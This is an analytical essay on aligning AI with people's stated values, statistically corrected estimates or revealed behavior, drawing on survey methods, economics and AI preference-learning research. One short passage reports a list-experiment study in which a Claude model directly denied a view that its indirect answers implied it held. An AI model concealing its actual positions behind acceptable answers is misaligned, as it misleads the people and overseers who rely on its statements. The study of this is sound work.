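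These results show that the public's rules changed the model, but Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how faithfully it followed them. The public model refused to write a scary story about death, which the researchers connect to the principle "Choose the response that is least scary." Participants may not have intended this, since those who agreed that AI shouldn't be scary could have been thinking of robots rather than horror fiction.

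### Did the participants have reasons to hide their views?

Two of Blair and colleagues' four conditions for misreporting may well have held. Participants had possible audiences, because the instructions said that a team of AI researchers would use the votes and because other participants could read any statement a participant submitted. Participants might also have guessed what the researchers preferred, since one of the sample rules rejected racism and sexism.

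Participants had less reason to think that anyone could trace their answers or that an unwelcome answer would harm them. The researchers gave each participant a random ID and did not collect names, although a cautious person might have worried about what the survey company knew. It is hard to see what participants stood to lose by casting an unwelcome vote. At least one proposed that AI "should not be trained with the principles of DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion), and the proposal failed for lack of support.

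Fear of other people therefore probably distorted the votes very little. It is harder to rule out that people voted to protect their self-image. Moderation was a more visible filter. If someone had openly asked for an AI that favored their own ethnic group, the moderators would probably have removed the statement as hateful. That may be the right policy, but it means the constitution reflects the organizers' values as well as the public's.

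### When statements record fear

Most people are not as free to speak as these participants were. People under authoritarian governments, for example, tend to overstate their support for the government. If such a government asked citizens to help write the rules for a national chatbot, they could endorse the government enthusiastically, and the developer would then align the chatbot with support that people had expressed out of fear.

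John Stuart Mill faced a version of this problem when he argued that citizens should vote in public because their votes affect others. He accepted the secret ballot where powerful people could coerce voters, but he favored open voting in 19th-century Britain because he believed that coercion there was declining and that voters' own selfishness had become the greater danger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that coercion falls hardest on people who depend on others, and that once it becomes serious it may be too late to restore secrecy.

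The best way to address people's fear of speaking openly is to let them vote anonymously and publish the resulting rules for everyone to read and criticize, which is roughly what Collective Constitutional AI did. An organization could also hold an open vote followed by a secret one, as Poland's Permanent Council did in the late 18th century. A large gap between the two would suggest that people were afraid to speak. Neither method helps if people don't believe their votes will stay secret, and they have good reason to doubt it where the state punishes dissent.

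### When an AI repeats the apparent consensus

In Kuran's theory, people hide their doubts partly because they think few others share them. An AI trained on public statements could make this worse. If millions of people ask it what their fellow citizens think and it reports near-universal support, each doubter has one more reason to keep quiet. The next round of training data then leaves out their doubts too. This is a prediction from the theory, and it would be difficult to test in the countries where it matters most.

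Even when people speak up, AI systems may lose what the minority said. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites a study by Zhu and colleagues in which language models' summaries systematically underrepresented minority views. The paper warns developers against collapsing diverse opinions into a false consensus. Elster said he would trust a democratic decision more if a minority had voted against it, because unanimity may reflect conformity.

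As a remedy, Beltoft and colleagues propose that a constitution mark each provision as settled, contested or underdetermined, where underdetermined means that the drafters deliberately left it open. For a contested provision, the constitution would print the minority's version next to the main one, with the same standing and a note of who supports it and why. The same body would write both versions, since otherwise the minority's case might be less well drafted. A model could then describe both positions, use the main one by default, or refer the question to a person.

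This would help with disagreement that people are willing to voice. But a provision is marked as contested only if someone argues that the disagreement is about values, persists after informed discussion and is shared by a whole group of people. If everyone is hiding the same doubt, nobody will make that argument. In simulations by Beltoft and colleagues, their process held up even when half the citizens were bad actors, as long as three quarters of the deliberating body meant well, but they simulated malicious participants, not frightened ones. A more modest safeguard is for the AI to say "most people say they support this" instead of "most people support this".

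### Whose statements count?

Procedures that rely on stated values favor people with the time, confidence and vocabulary to state them. Elster warned that people who meet a demanding standard of participation are disproportionately privileged. Collective Constitutional AI screened out people who hadn't been following AI news, though AI may affect them as much as anyone. People who conform easily also gain influence, because others agree with their statements, which then pass any test of consensus.

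Voting reduces the first problem, since people can support a rule that they couldn't have written. The average participant in Collective Constitutional AI cast 34 votes but submitted only about one statement. In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries instead ranked four possible answers to each of several prompts. They could explain their rankings in their native language, but they had to read English.

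OpenAI then had an AI model rank the same answers according to the company's Model Spec. The model's rankings matched the participants' about 80 percent of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI adopted some of the changes proposed in response to the rankings, postponed others and rejected the rest.

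In Sagoff's terms, Collective Constitutional AI mostly addressed people as citizens, since it asked what rules an AI should follow. OpenAI asked participants to rank answers by their own preference, which is closer to addressing them as consumers. The company acknowledged that participants hadn't necessarily considered wider effects, such as large-scale political persuasion, and its own staff weighed those effects afterwards. That may have been prudent, but it left the company to make the judgments that participants could have made as citizens.

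Neither project gave the public binding power. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) concludes that AI companies have explored democratic methods of alignment without meaningfully adopting them, and that they have little incentive to share control. So the argument from accountability applies only in part, because people can read and criticize the published rules but can't make a developer change them.

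### Shared words, different meanings

People can also agree on a statement without agreeing on what it means. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analyzed how 1,500 people from 75 countries said an AI should behave. The answers come from PRISM, the dataset that Ghafouri and colleagues used in their study of unstable ratings. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49 percent, and no other value reached 25 percent.

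But people meant different things by truthfulness. Some wanted facts backed by experts or reliable sources, some wanted to hear all sides and decide for themselves, and some wanted unpopular claims that they thought others were suppressing. A model that follows expert consensus would please the first group and might seem dishonest to the last. Other requests conflicted directly. Of the 15 percent who mentioned how human the AI should seem, 57 percent wanted it to be humanlike and 33 percent didn't. Of those who mentioned safety restrictions, 65 percent were in favor and 23 percent were against.

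Stated values may also mislead because of what people leave out. Only 2 percent asked for privacy, but the American public constitution, which required at least 72 percent agreement in each opinion group, included a principle about it. The samples differ, but a likely explanation is that people endorse privacy when they see it on a list but don't think of it when they answer an open-ended question. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale describe the answers as "top of mind" preferences, since most people finished the survey of about 20 questions in around 13 minutes. The coding of the answers was also partly subjective, and two human coders reached only moderate agreement.

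Developers can reduce this vagueness by asking people about concrete cases as well as principles. If the participants in Collective Constitutional AI had seen the refusal to write a scary story, they could have said whether they had intended it. Huang and colleagues suggest showing participants examples of a model's behavior and letting them discuss the rules together.

### Should the assistant follow the 90 percent?

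Suppose the hiring company believes the 90 percent of recruiters who said they rejected favoritism, but 12 in every 100 recruiters were hiding the opposite view.

If the assistant is supposed to satisfy recruiters' actual preferences, the company has made an error, but the error would change a shared assistant's choices only in close cases.

On the citizen's view, the company has made an improvement. The assistant's decisions affect applicants, who had no say in the survey, so it should follow the rule the recruiters are prepared to defend to them. On Frankfurt's view, whether this is an improvement depends on how the 12 regard their own preference. The assistant does what those who are ashamed of it would want of themselves, but it overrides those who were only afraid of the personnel department. The company can't tell how many of each there are.

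The citizen's view is more convincing here because a hiring tool makes decisions about other people. The company still should not announce that 90 percent of its recruiters believe in equal treatment, since it knows only that 90 percent are willing to say they do. Their willingness to say it is enough to justify adopting the rule and holding them to it.

However, the company was lucky in what its recruiters felt pressure to say. Suppose another firm's owner openly prefers people from his own region. Most of the recruiters privately think this is wrong, but 90 percent tell him that the assistant should share his preference. If the firm aligns the assistant with the recruiters' stated values, it will automate discrimination that most of them oppose. Recruiters in both firms adjusted their answers to their audience, but in the second firm that audience was the owner, who had power over their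 jobs. Elster's argument requires an audience that expects impartial reasons. A company that wants the benefit of stated values should therefore let recruiters vote on the rule in secret, then have someone defend the result in front of applicants.

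## What are the costs of aligning AI with corrected estimates?

Suppose a firm's owner prefers people from his own region, and his recruiters vote on whether their AI assistant should share that preference. A secret vote would show their real views only if they trusted the secrecy. Suppose they don't, and 90 percent vote in favor, but a list experiment then puts true support at 35 percent. The owner can't punish anyone for that result, because he can't tell which recruiters disagree with him. A firm that trusted the estimate could avoid automating discrimination that most of its recruiters oppose.

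A corrected estimate can give some weight to the views of people who can't speak safely, which matters most under authoritarian governments. A chatbot trained on corrected figures could tell citizens that support for the government is probably lower than it looks. In Kuran's theory, that would weaken the belief that keeps doubters quiet. Blair and colleagues write that the safety of respondents and research staff may justify a list experiment even when it makes the estimate less precise.

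The protection covers individuals but not groups. If an estimate shows that hidden opposition is concentrated in one province, the government can punish that province without knowing which residents oppose it.

### Where a correction could enter

A developer would first measure the bias for a particular question and group. The simplest use of the result is to adjust a policy threshold. Suppose the original hiring company will adopt a rule against favoritism if 80 percent of its recruiters support it. When asked directly, 90 percent say they do, but the corrected estimate is 78 percent. The rule fails whether the company subtracts 12 points from the stated support or raises the required level of stated support to 92 percent.

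The developer could also reweight the ratings. If each choice of the shortlist that leans toward the team's own national origin counted 2.2 times, and each choice of the neutral one 0.87 times, the recorded split of 10 to 90 would become 22 to 78. But the recruiters who openly chose the leaning shortlist would then stand in for those who concealed their view, and the two groups may differ in other ways. If the open ones are mostly senior staff who also like long résumés, the reward model will favor long résumés too strongly.

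Finally, the developer could change the distribution of opinions that a model learns to represent. If a user asked how many recruiters favor their own national origin, the model's answer would be 22 percent instead of 10. This use carries the least moral risk because it changes the model's description of recruiters and does not have to change how the model treats applicants.

### The nearest attempts

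Nobody appears to have published a project that does any of this with an estimate of what people conceal. The closest technical work corrects for random errors in ratings. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that a known share q of recorded preferences point the wrong way. Their training method offsets these errors on average. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) pursues the same aim for reward models. For a simple share, the correction for such errors is Warner's estimator in another form:

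true share = (recorded share − q) / (1 − 2q)

This formula moves the estimate in the wrong direction when people conceal their preferences. In the hiring example, 12 percent of the recorded choices are reversed, and the leaning shortlist gets 10 percent of them. The formula gives (0.10 − 0.12) / (1 − 0.24), or about −3 percent, but the true share is 22 percent. The formula assumes that people err equally often in both directions, so it attributes most of a small minority's recorded choices to error and lowers the estimate further.

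*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) allows for labels that always flip one way. But its proof relies on the label swapping when the two answers swap places, whereas a recruiter who is hiding a preference avoids the shortlist that leans toward it, whether it appears first or second. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) comes closer to modelling this because it lets the chance of a flip depend on the content of the answers, but it still has to find the pattern in the preference data. If everyone who holds a view hides it in the same way, those data look just like the data from a group that doesn't hold it, and only outside evidence such as an indirect survey could tell them apart.

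Other researchers have tried to correct simulated opinions. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* gave three models the profiles of 5,441 imaginary Americans and found the models' answers more socially desirable than those of real Americans. Asking what "this respondent" would think, with some changes of wording, brought two of the models closer to the real answers. Asking for sincerity showed no systematic benefit. However, the benchmark was Americans' direct answers to a survey, so the target was still stated values.

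A developer can't get the missing correction simply by giving a model an indirect survey. In *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026) asked eleven language models and about 500 people per survey to judge short descriptions of imaginary people. This method makes it less obvious to human respondents that the study is about prejudice. The human respondents rated Muslims and people from mostly Muslim countries as less socially close. Some models did the reverse, rating Syrians above Poles. The indirect format didn't remove the models' trained preference for acceptable answers.

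*Hidden Topics* (Chupilkin, 2026) used list experiments to study AI models rather than the public. When asked directly, Claude Sonnet 4.5 never agreed that torture can sometimes be justified, but its counts of how many listed statements it agreed with implied some agreement.

### When correcting makes things worse

Blair and colleagues calculated that, with 2,000 respondents, a list experiment is more accurate than a direct question only if the bias in direct answers exceeds about 4 points. If the bias is 3 points, the typical error, including sampling error, is about 3.2 points for the direct question and about 4.1 for the list, so a developer who replaces the direct answer with the list estimate will usually do worse. By this standard, the average bias is worth correcting in estimates of support for authoritarian governments, but not in estimates of religious prejudice or hostility to gay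 people.

The typical bias in past studies is no substitute for measuring the bias in a new one. Blair and colleagues put the plausible range of bias in a new study at −26 to +19 points across all the topics that researchers expect people to underreport, even wider than their range for vote buying.

Separate corrections for separate groups are harder still. With a sample of 2,000, the smallest difference between groups that a list experiment can reliably detect is 20 points, and raising the sample to 3,000 only lowers this to about 18. Collective Constitutional AI, which sorted about 1,000 Americans into two opinion groups, would have had little chance of correcting each group's votes, because a typical list estimate for a group of 500 has a standard error of about 8 points. But one correction for everybody is also risky. If one group hides 12 points of support for something and an equally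 large group hides none, a common correction of 6 points will be wrong for both.

A correction can also be precise enough and still miss most of the behavior it is meant to detect. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau et al., 2026) reports a survey of 2,500 workers on Prolific, a platform for paid research tasks. When asked directly, 11.3 percent said they had used an AI tool to help complete a study. A double list experiment gave 14.2 percent, which was not significantly different. Yet among 408 other workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly and shared their chat histories, 68 percent had used AI to help complete a study.

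About 63 percent of the surveyed workers also used ChatGPT weekly. If they behaved like the 408, at least 43 percent of the whole sample had used AI on a study, three times the list estimate. The comparison is rough because the 408 averaged about 1,750 submissions each, so a single misclassified chat could get someone wrongly counted as a user, and because the surveyed workers may have forgotten minor uses. But a developer who saw only the survey would have concluded there was little to correct.

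Even a perfect group estimate would be of little use to a personal assistant. Of every 100 recruiters, 90 said no, and 12 of those 90 are concealing the view. If an assistant assumed that a user who said no was concealing the view, it would be wrong 87 percent of the time.

### Combining the two answers

A developer can use both the direct answer and the list. Suppose about 2,000 recruiters answer each question. The list gives 22 percent with a standard error of 4 points, and the direct question gives 10 percent with a standard error of 0.7 points. The direct answer is precise but may be biased, so the developer also needs a prior, a judgment about the likely bias made before seeing the data. Say the prior is centered on zero with a standard deviation of 5 points, so that a bias of more than 10 points in either direction would be surprising.

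The usual method weights each estimate by the inverse of its variance, after adding the uncertainty about the bias to the direct answer's variance:

- weight of the list = 1 / 4² = 0.0625
- weight of the direct answer = 1 / (0.7² + 5²) = 0.0392
- combined estimate = (0.0625 × 22 + 0.0392 × 10) / (0.0625 + 0.0392) = 17.4 percent

The answer depends heavily on the prior. The last column of the table converts each estimate into the leaning shortlist's score relative to the neutral one under the RLHF formula.

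| Standard deviation of the prior for the bias | Combined estimate | 95 percent interval | Relative score of the leaning shortlist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points (certain there is no bias) | 10.4% | 9 to 12% | −2.2 |
| 2 points | 12.6% | 9 to 16% | −1.9 |
| 5 points | 17.4% | 11 to 24% | −1.6 |
| 11 points | 20.6% | 13 to 28% | −1.3 |

The range of −26 to +19 points in past studies corresponds to a standard deviation of about 11, so a developer with no special knowledge of recruiters should probably use a value near the one in the last row. If an earlier start date were worth 1.5 points, an assistant built on the last row would choose the leaning shortlist, and an assistant built on any other row would reject it.

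All four rows also assume that the list is unbiased. Lists sometimes produce false positives. A developer whose uncertainty about the list was also 5 points would get 14.6 percent instead of 17.4.

*Improving studies of sensitive topics using prior evidence* (Lu and Traunmüller, 2026) turns this kind of combination into a general Bayesian method for list experiments. The method uses outside evidence, such as the direct answers, as the prior and updates it with the list data. In a Nicaraguan survey, under 3 percent of respondents said that someone had offered them a gift for their vote, while a list experiment gave an estimate of 24 percent. Using the direct answers as the prior cut the variance of the estimate by 45 percent. Using answers to a less incriminating question, about gifts in the respondent's neighborhood, cut it by 75 percent.

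Because direct answers may be biased, Lu and Traunmüller also offer a more cautious prior, whose standard deviation is at least as large as the gap between the two estimates. They apply both versions to regression coefficients, but the same rules work for a simple share. In the hiring example, using the direct answers with their own standard error gives 10.4 percent. The cautious version widens the prior's standard deviation to 12 points and gives 20.8 percent. In their simulations, the cautious version stays unbiased however many people misreport, provided the list is sound. When the two estimates differ this much, though, it adds little precision, lowering the standard error only from 4.0 to 3.8 points.

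### Can people make the correction in their heads?

A developer might discount flattering answers by intuition instead of correcting them statistically. Brownback, Burke and Gagnon-Bartsch (2023), in *Inference from Biased Polls*, tested how well people do this. They offered 91 students eight real choices, such as giving a dollar to a children's hospital or stealing a dollar from another participant, and asked 96 others what they would do. In the hospital case, 75 percent of those asked said they would donate, but 62 percent of those with real money at stake did.

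In another 271 participations, people tried to predict the real choices. They made a first guess, saw ten responses drawn at random from either the real choices or the claims, and then guessed again. For every percentage point by which the sample differed from their first guess, they moved their guess by 0.55 points if the sample came from claims and 0.72 if it came from choices, so they distrusted claims to some extent.

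People misjudged when to distrust claims. They rightly gave a sample of claims less weight than a similar sample of choices when the claims looked more virtuous than they had expected. Claims that looked less virtuous than expected should have received more weight than choices, since few people lie to make themselves look bad, but people gave the two almost equal weight. They also didn't discount claims more for the actions where claims were more inflated. For the hospital donation, which had the largest bias of the eight actions, they didn't discount the claims at all.

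The groups were small, so the measured biases are uncertain. The 13-point gap for the hospital has a standard error of nearly 7 points, and measurement noise may explain some of the predictors' apparent failure to match the size of the bias. All the participants came from one university. Still, when 39 other students rated how good or bad each action seemed, their ratings generally indicated where claims would be inflated. People seem to know which answers are flattering but not to use that knowledge when they read a poll.

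Brownback and colleagues recommend regular audits with list experiments or randomized response to recalibrate polls. AI developers could start with a cheaper step based on their sentiment ratings, asking a few dozen people how each possible answer would make someone look. They could then save the expensive indirect surveys for the questions where those ratings differ most between answers.

### What did the respondents agree to?

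Researchers can make a group estimate without breaking their promise that nobody will learn which statements a person agrees with. But a recruiter who reports agreeing with three statements has consented only to being counted, and may be horrified to learn that the count helped teach an assistant to favor certain applicants. Some recruiters may have concealed their preference because they didn't want anyone to act on it.

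Secret ballots also turn hidden opinions into decisions, and few people object to them for that reason. But voters know they are voting, while survey respondents may not know that their answers will be used to align an AI. A developer could remove much of this problem by telling respondents beforehand what the estimate is for.

Telling respondents that a count has consequences would give them a reason to manipulate it. In a list experiment with 2,000 people, about 1,000 see the sensitive statement. If 40 of them each report three statements too many, the estimate rises by 12 points. The same 40 people could move a secret ballot of 2,000 by only 2 points, because each can add only one vote. The cheating would also be hard to trace because of the same privacy that protects honest respondents.

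### Arguing with a number

A rejected applicant can't argue with a preference that exists only as an estimate, because no recruiter has defended it. The applicant can challenge the statistics, but most applicants would need expert help to do that.

This objection is weaker when people hide a view out of fear. Citizens who secretly oppose a government usually have reasons and would give them if they could. Even then, a large gap between stated and corrected support is more useful as evidence that people need a safer way to speak than as a training target, because the estimate doesn't include what they would say.

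Someone also has to choose the correction, and that choice determines the result. An employer could pick the last row of the table if it wanted to favor its own national origin, or the first if it didn't. A government could announce that a list experiment had revealed a silent majority in its favor. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend dropping inconsistent ratings, and whoever decides which ones to drop has similar power.

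Lu and Traunmüller respond to the charge of subjectivity by noting that every statistical model involves judgment and that their priors come from data. That is a fair reply for published research, because readers can redo the analysis with another prior, but it is much less reassuring when a company uses the estimate privately to set an assistant's behavior. At a minimum, the company should fix the list, the prior and the decision rule before collecting any answers, and publish the uncorrected figure next to the corrected one. An outside body would be better placed to make those choices, since the company may care which way the assistant leans.

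### Guessing what one person hides

A language model could try to estimate the concealed values of a particular user, which a list experiment can't do. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab et al., 2023) showed that models could infer traits such as location, income and sex from people's Reddit posts, with up to 85 percent accuracy. The paper presented this ability as a threat to privacy, but a developer who wanted assistants to follow people's real values might see it as a form of correction.

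Correction may work worst on the traits people are most likely to hide. *PACIFIC* (2026) reports a test in which a model inferred personality traits with 86 percent accuracy from choices among answers, but only 55 percent from the user's stated preferences. From the stated preferences, it identified every "high" trait correctly but only 0 to 40 percent of the "low" ones, such as a liking for routine over new experiences. The paper attributes this to RLHF, which it says had taught the model to avoid judgments that sound unflattering. If so, a model used to correct for people's social desirability bias has such a bias itself.

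Even a model whose accuracy sounds high would also produce many false accusations. Suppose a model could detect a preference for one's own national origin with 85 percent accuracy, both for recruiters who have it and for those who don't. Of every 100 recruiters, 90 denied the preference, and 12 of those 90 were concealing it. The model would flag about 10 of those 12, along with about 12 of the 78 who were telling the truth. More than half of the people it flagged would be innocent, and they would have no obvious way to prove it.

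Correct guesses about a person's hidden values could do more damage than wrong ones. A list experiment does not reveal what an individual recruiter is hiding, but an inference about one person creates a record that an employer, a court or a government might obtain. Where people hide their views because honesty is dangerous, a tool that makes such inferences would remove the protection that justified using indirect methods. An assistant can instead ask users what they value and let them decline to answer.

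Developers could instead make honesty safer before anyone gives a rating. *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback* (2023) applies Warner's randomized response to raters' choices, and *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025) develops the idea further. A randomizer passes on each rater's true choice with probability e^ε / (e^ε + 1) and otherwise reverses it. A smaller ε gives more privacy. At ε = 1.1, the randomizer passes on the true choice about 75 percent of the time, as with the spinner in Warner's method. The developer knows the reversal rate and can correct for it.

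These papers aim to protect raters' privacy, not to correct social desirability bias. But a rater who trusted the randomizer would have less reason to misreport a choice, and the developer would not need to guess how much people were hiding. The method does require more data. Chowdhury and colleagues prove an error bound for training on flipped preferences. A flip rate of 25 percent doubles that bound, so a developer would need about four times as many comparisons to restore it.

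## What are the costs of aligning AI with revealed behavior?

A developer who aligns an AI with what people do doesn't need them to answer honestly or to trust an indirect survey method. Behavioral evidence is also easy to collect, because people click, buy and shortlist whether or not anyone is surveying them. In the hiring example, it gave the highest of the three figures, 35 percent. But it is hard to know what the recruiters' past shortlists reveal.

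### Preference defined as choice

The idea that choices reveal preferences comes from economics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), economists once explained decisions by the pleasure people hoped to get from them. In the early 20th century, Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody could measure pleasure accurately and argued that economists should record only which of two things a person prefers. In 1938, Paul Samuelson went further and proposed defining preference in terms of choice, without reference to mental states.

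In Samuelson's view, saying that a woman prefers tea means only that she chooses it, whereas in the older view her preference is the reason she chooses it. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* explains that consistency then becomes a property of the choices themselves. If she takes tea when she could have had coffee, and coffee when she could have had tea, her choices are inconsistent, whatever her reasons.

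Most economists never accepted the radical version of Samuelson's view, and today they usually treat preferences as something in the mind. But online platforms often work as if he had been right, since their ranking software treats a click as a sign that the user wants more of the same.

The economist Amartya Sen challenged the link between choice and preference in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973) and again in a 1977 essay. According to a passage quoted in the blog post *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006), economists used a single preference ordering to reflect a person's interests, represent their welfare, summarize their idea of what should be done, and describe their actual choices. Sen doubted that one ordering could do all of this, and wrote that a person with no use for these distinctions "must be a bit of a fool".

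A recruiter who shortlists someone from their own country may want an easy colleague, owe a friend a favor, believe the candidate is better, or be following a manager's orders. The shortlist doesn't show which motive it was, and the motive matters for prediction as well as for ethics. If the recruiter was following orders, they will stop when the manager leaves, but an assistant trained on the old shortlists will keep favoring candidates from that country.

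### When choices go against the chooser's interests

Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008), in *How are Preferences Revealed?*, distinguish revealed preferences from normative preferences, which represent a person's actual interests. The two coincide when a child picks chocolate ice cream over vanilla. They may differ when a worker puts all her retirement savings into her employer's stock. In surveys, workers on average rated their employer's stock as less risky than a diversified fund, so her choice may reflect a mistake about risk.

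Beshears and colleagues describe five warning signs that the two kinds of preference differ. One is that people didn't actively choose. At four American companies where new employees had to sign up for a retirement plan, between 25 and 43 percent had joined six months after being hired. When the companies enrolled people automatically and let them opt out, the figure was between 86 and 96 percent. Behavior alone would suggest that most employees wanted to stay out when they had to sign up, but wanted to join when enrollment was automatic.

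Complexity also distorts choices. Enrollment was 1.5 to 2 percentage points lower for every ten extra funds on a retirement plan's menu. A lack of personal experience distorts choices too. After Enron and WorldCom collapsed, workers at other firms did little to reduce their holdings of their own employer's stock. Marketing helps to explain why people pay very different fees for funds that track the same 500 companies.

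The remaining warning sign is a delay between costs and benefits, which Beshears and colleagues illustrate with a small calculation. Suppose a task costs 4 units of effort and brings a benefit of 6 one period later, and that a person counts everything in the future at half its value. Then:

- viewed well in advance, the task is worth (½ × 6) − (½ × 4) = +1, so the person plans to do it
- on the day itself, it is worth (½ × 6) − 4 = −1, so the person puts it off

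A student might ask an AI tutor on Sunday to make them work through every problem, then ask it for the answers on Thursday night. Both requests are real choices, and the choices alone don't determine which one the tutor should follow.

Beshears and colleagues recommend combining six methods for inferring people's interests from their behavior. These include studying decisions that people had to make actively, explicitly modeling people's errors, and asking people what they prefer. A developer who turned to behavior to avoid relying on stated preferences may therefore still need them.

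Some of the hiring company's 35 percent could come from passive choice. If its software lists referrals from current staff first and busy recruiters work down from the top, the shortlists partly reflect a default that a programmer chose.

### Showing an AI or telling it

One clear advantage of choices is that people don't have to put them into words. The best direct comparison of choices with written prompts is the lottery experiment by Ellis and Huang. An AI agent given a participant's choices in 13 pairs of lotteries predicted 74 percent of the choices in 13 new pairs, and an agent given only the participant's written prompt predicted 71 percent. An agent with no information about the participant predicted 65 percent, so the choices added nine points and the prompt added six. The difference between the two is less than half a question out of 13.

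Two choices were enough to match the prompt if they came from the harder pairs or from pairs designed to expose departures from standard economic theory. Two choices from the easy pairs raised accuracy only to 68 percent. Most of those pairs had an obviously better option, and a choice reveals little if almost everyone would make it.

Individual results varied a good deal around the average. Choices worked better for 46 percent of participants and prompts for 28 percent, with the rest tied. Participants couldn't tell which group they were in. When Ellis and Huang asked them to hand their decisions to one of the two agents, 56 percent of those without a tie picked the more accurate one, which is not significantly better than chance.

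Choices had their largest advantage among people whose decisions broke the rules of expected utility, the standard theory of rational choice under risk. For example, someone might prefer a certain prize to an 80 percent chance of a larger one, but prefer a 20 percent chance of the larger prize to a 25 percent chance of the smaller. The second pair divides both chances in the first by four, so under the standard theory the preference shouldn't reverse. Among people who showed no such reversals, the two agents did about equally well. Ellis and Huang suggest that people who did show them had more complicated tastes, which are harder to describe.

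Some of these reversals may instead be mistakes that the agent with the choice data was better at copying. The experiment can't rule this out, because it scored both agents by what the participants did next. If someone wrote "never chase long shots" and then chased one, the choice counted against the prompt, even if the prompt expressed what the person would rather have done.

Participants had little reason to hide their taste in lotteries, so the three-point gap doesn't measure concealment, and it may not predict how statements and choices compare on immigration or race. Ellis and Huang leave social desirability bias to future research and point out that it would make the results harder to judge, because a person's true preference would no longer be clear.

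In a test where an agent had both kinds of evidence and the two pointed to different lotteries, Claude Opus 4.5 followed the written prompt 67 percent of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 49 percent of the time. A developer who supplies both without saying how to weigh them therefore accepts whatever weighting the model uses.

### Praising one car and buying another

People's statements and behavior can also diverge when they fully understand their own preferences. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) reports six online surveys about driverless cars that have to kill either their passengers or a group of pedestrians. In the first, 76 percent of 182 Americans thought it more moral for the car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians.

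Far fewer wanted to own such a car. In another of the surveys, people who imagined riding with a family member still leaned toward calling the sacrifice moral, but their median likelihood of buying a car that would sacrifice its passengers was 19 on a 100-point scale, against 50 for a car that protected them no matter what. In a third survey, people divided 100 points among several ways of programming a car. The program that kills its own passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality, 50 as a program for other people's cars, and 33 as a program for a car they would buy themselves.

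Ordinary self-interest accounts for both the noble answer and the purchase answer. These people weren't using the noble answer to hide their selfishness, since they told the researchers about it. Mayer and colleagues likewise found that a guarantee of privacy made hardly any difference to how many people would save themselves.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that everyone in a town owns one car, each car has a one-in-a-million chance per year of facing this dilemma, and all residents are equally likely to be among the ten pedestrians. If every car protects its passenger, each resident faces a yearly risk of ten in a million, as a pedestrian. If every car sacrifices its passenger, that risk falls to only one in a million, as a passenger. Yet whatever the neighbors drive, a resident who switches to a protective car lowers their own risk by one in a million and passes almost all of the added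 danger to other people.

A person can sincerely want everyone to have cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save others and still buy one that protects its passengers, just as someone can support a tax without paying it before it is required. A manufacturer that treated sales as evidence of which cars people want everyone to have would fill the roads with cars that its own customers think are worse for everyone.

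Bonnefon and colleagues found little support for a law, the usual remedy for such a dilemma. Even in the scenario with the most support, average agreement was probably between 33 and 46 on a 100-point scale. The median likelihood of buying a driverless car was 59 without regulation and 21 with it. Since driverless cars might prevent up to 90 percent of accidents, a law that put buyers off could cause more deaths than it prevented. An AI can't do much good if nobody uses it, so behavior is worth studying even if it is a poor moral guide.

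However, nobody in these surveys bought a car. Participants received 25 cents to say whether they would buy one that was not yet on sale, so their purchase answers are also statements. The surveys therefore compare what people say as citizens with what they say as consumers. Actual buyers would also think about price and might never find out how the car was programmed.

### One user with two minds

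A car buyer has time to think, but much of the behavior that online companies record is close to reflex. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares it to eating potato chips at a party. A host who sees an empty bowl may conclude that the guest loves chips and refill it, even though the guest may be hoping that someone will take it away.

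In their model, two selves share one user. The impulsive self reacts only to the current post or video, and if it is tempting, goes straight to the next one. The reflective self decides whether to open the app in the first place. It can also close the app, but only after an item that fails to tempt the impulsive self. Four quantities determine what happens:

- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self, for as long as it is interested
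- W is the value of whatever else the user could be doing
- q is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more
- p is the chance that an item tempts the impulsive self into another one

The model then gives the following averages for a visit:

items viewed = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p)

The first term in each line covers the part of the visit the reflective self wanted. The second covers the items the user watches after the reflective self has had enough, each of which takes time worth W. If the net benefit would be negative, the reflective self never opens the app.

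The table uses invented values, with v = 1.5 and W = 1.

| Content | q | p | Items viewed per visit | Net benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Holds the user's interest for longer | 0.86 | 0 | 7 | 3.5 |
| More tempting | 0.80 | 0.67 | 7 | 0.5 |
| More tempting still | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 (the user has quit) |

A company that measures the length of visits sees the same improvement, from five items to seven, in the second row and the third, although the user is better off in one case and has lost most of the benefit in the other. If the company responds to the longer visits by making the content even more tempting, visits keep getting longer until the user abruptly leaves. Visits are longest, at 7.5 items, when the user gains nothing from them.

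Temptation isn't always bad, because enjoyable content is often worthwhile too. Suppose that v rises steadily from 1.5 toward 2.5 as p goes from 0 to 1. The user then does best with visits of about six items, and up to that point longer visits mean a happier user. A company that maximizes visit length would extend visits to almost 12 items, where the user's benefit is back to zero.

Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the company wants only to make its users happy, so the harm comes from a wrong inference rather than greed. They also assume that the reflective self's preferences are the real ones. This second assumption is reasonable for someone who deletes an app in disgust, but less obviously so for someone who enjoys an evening of silly videos and disapproves of it the next morning.

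### What Twitter's ranking favored

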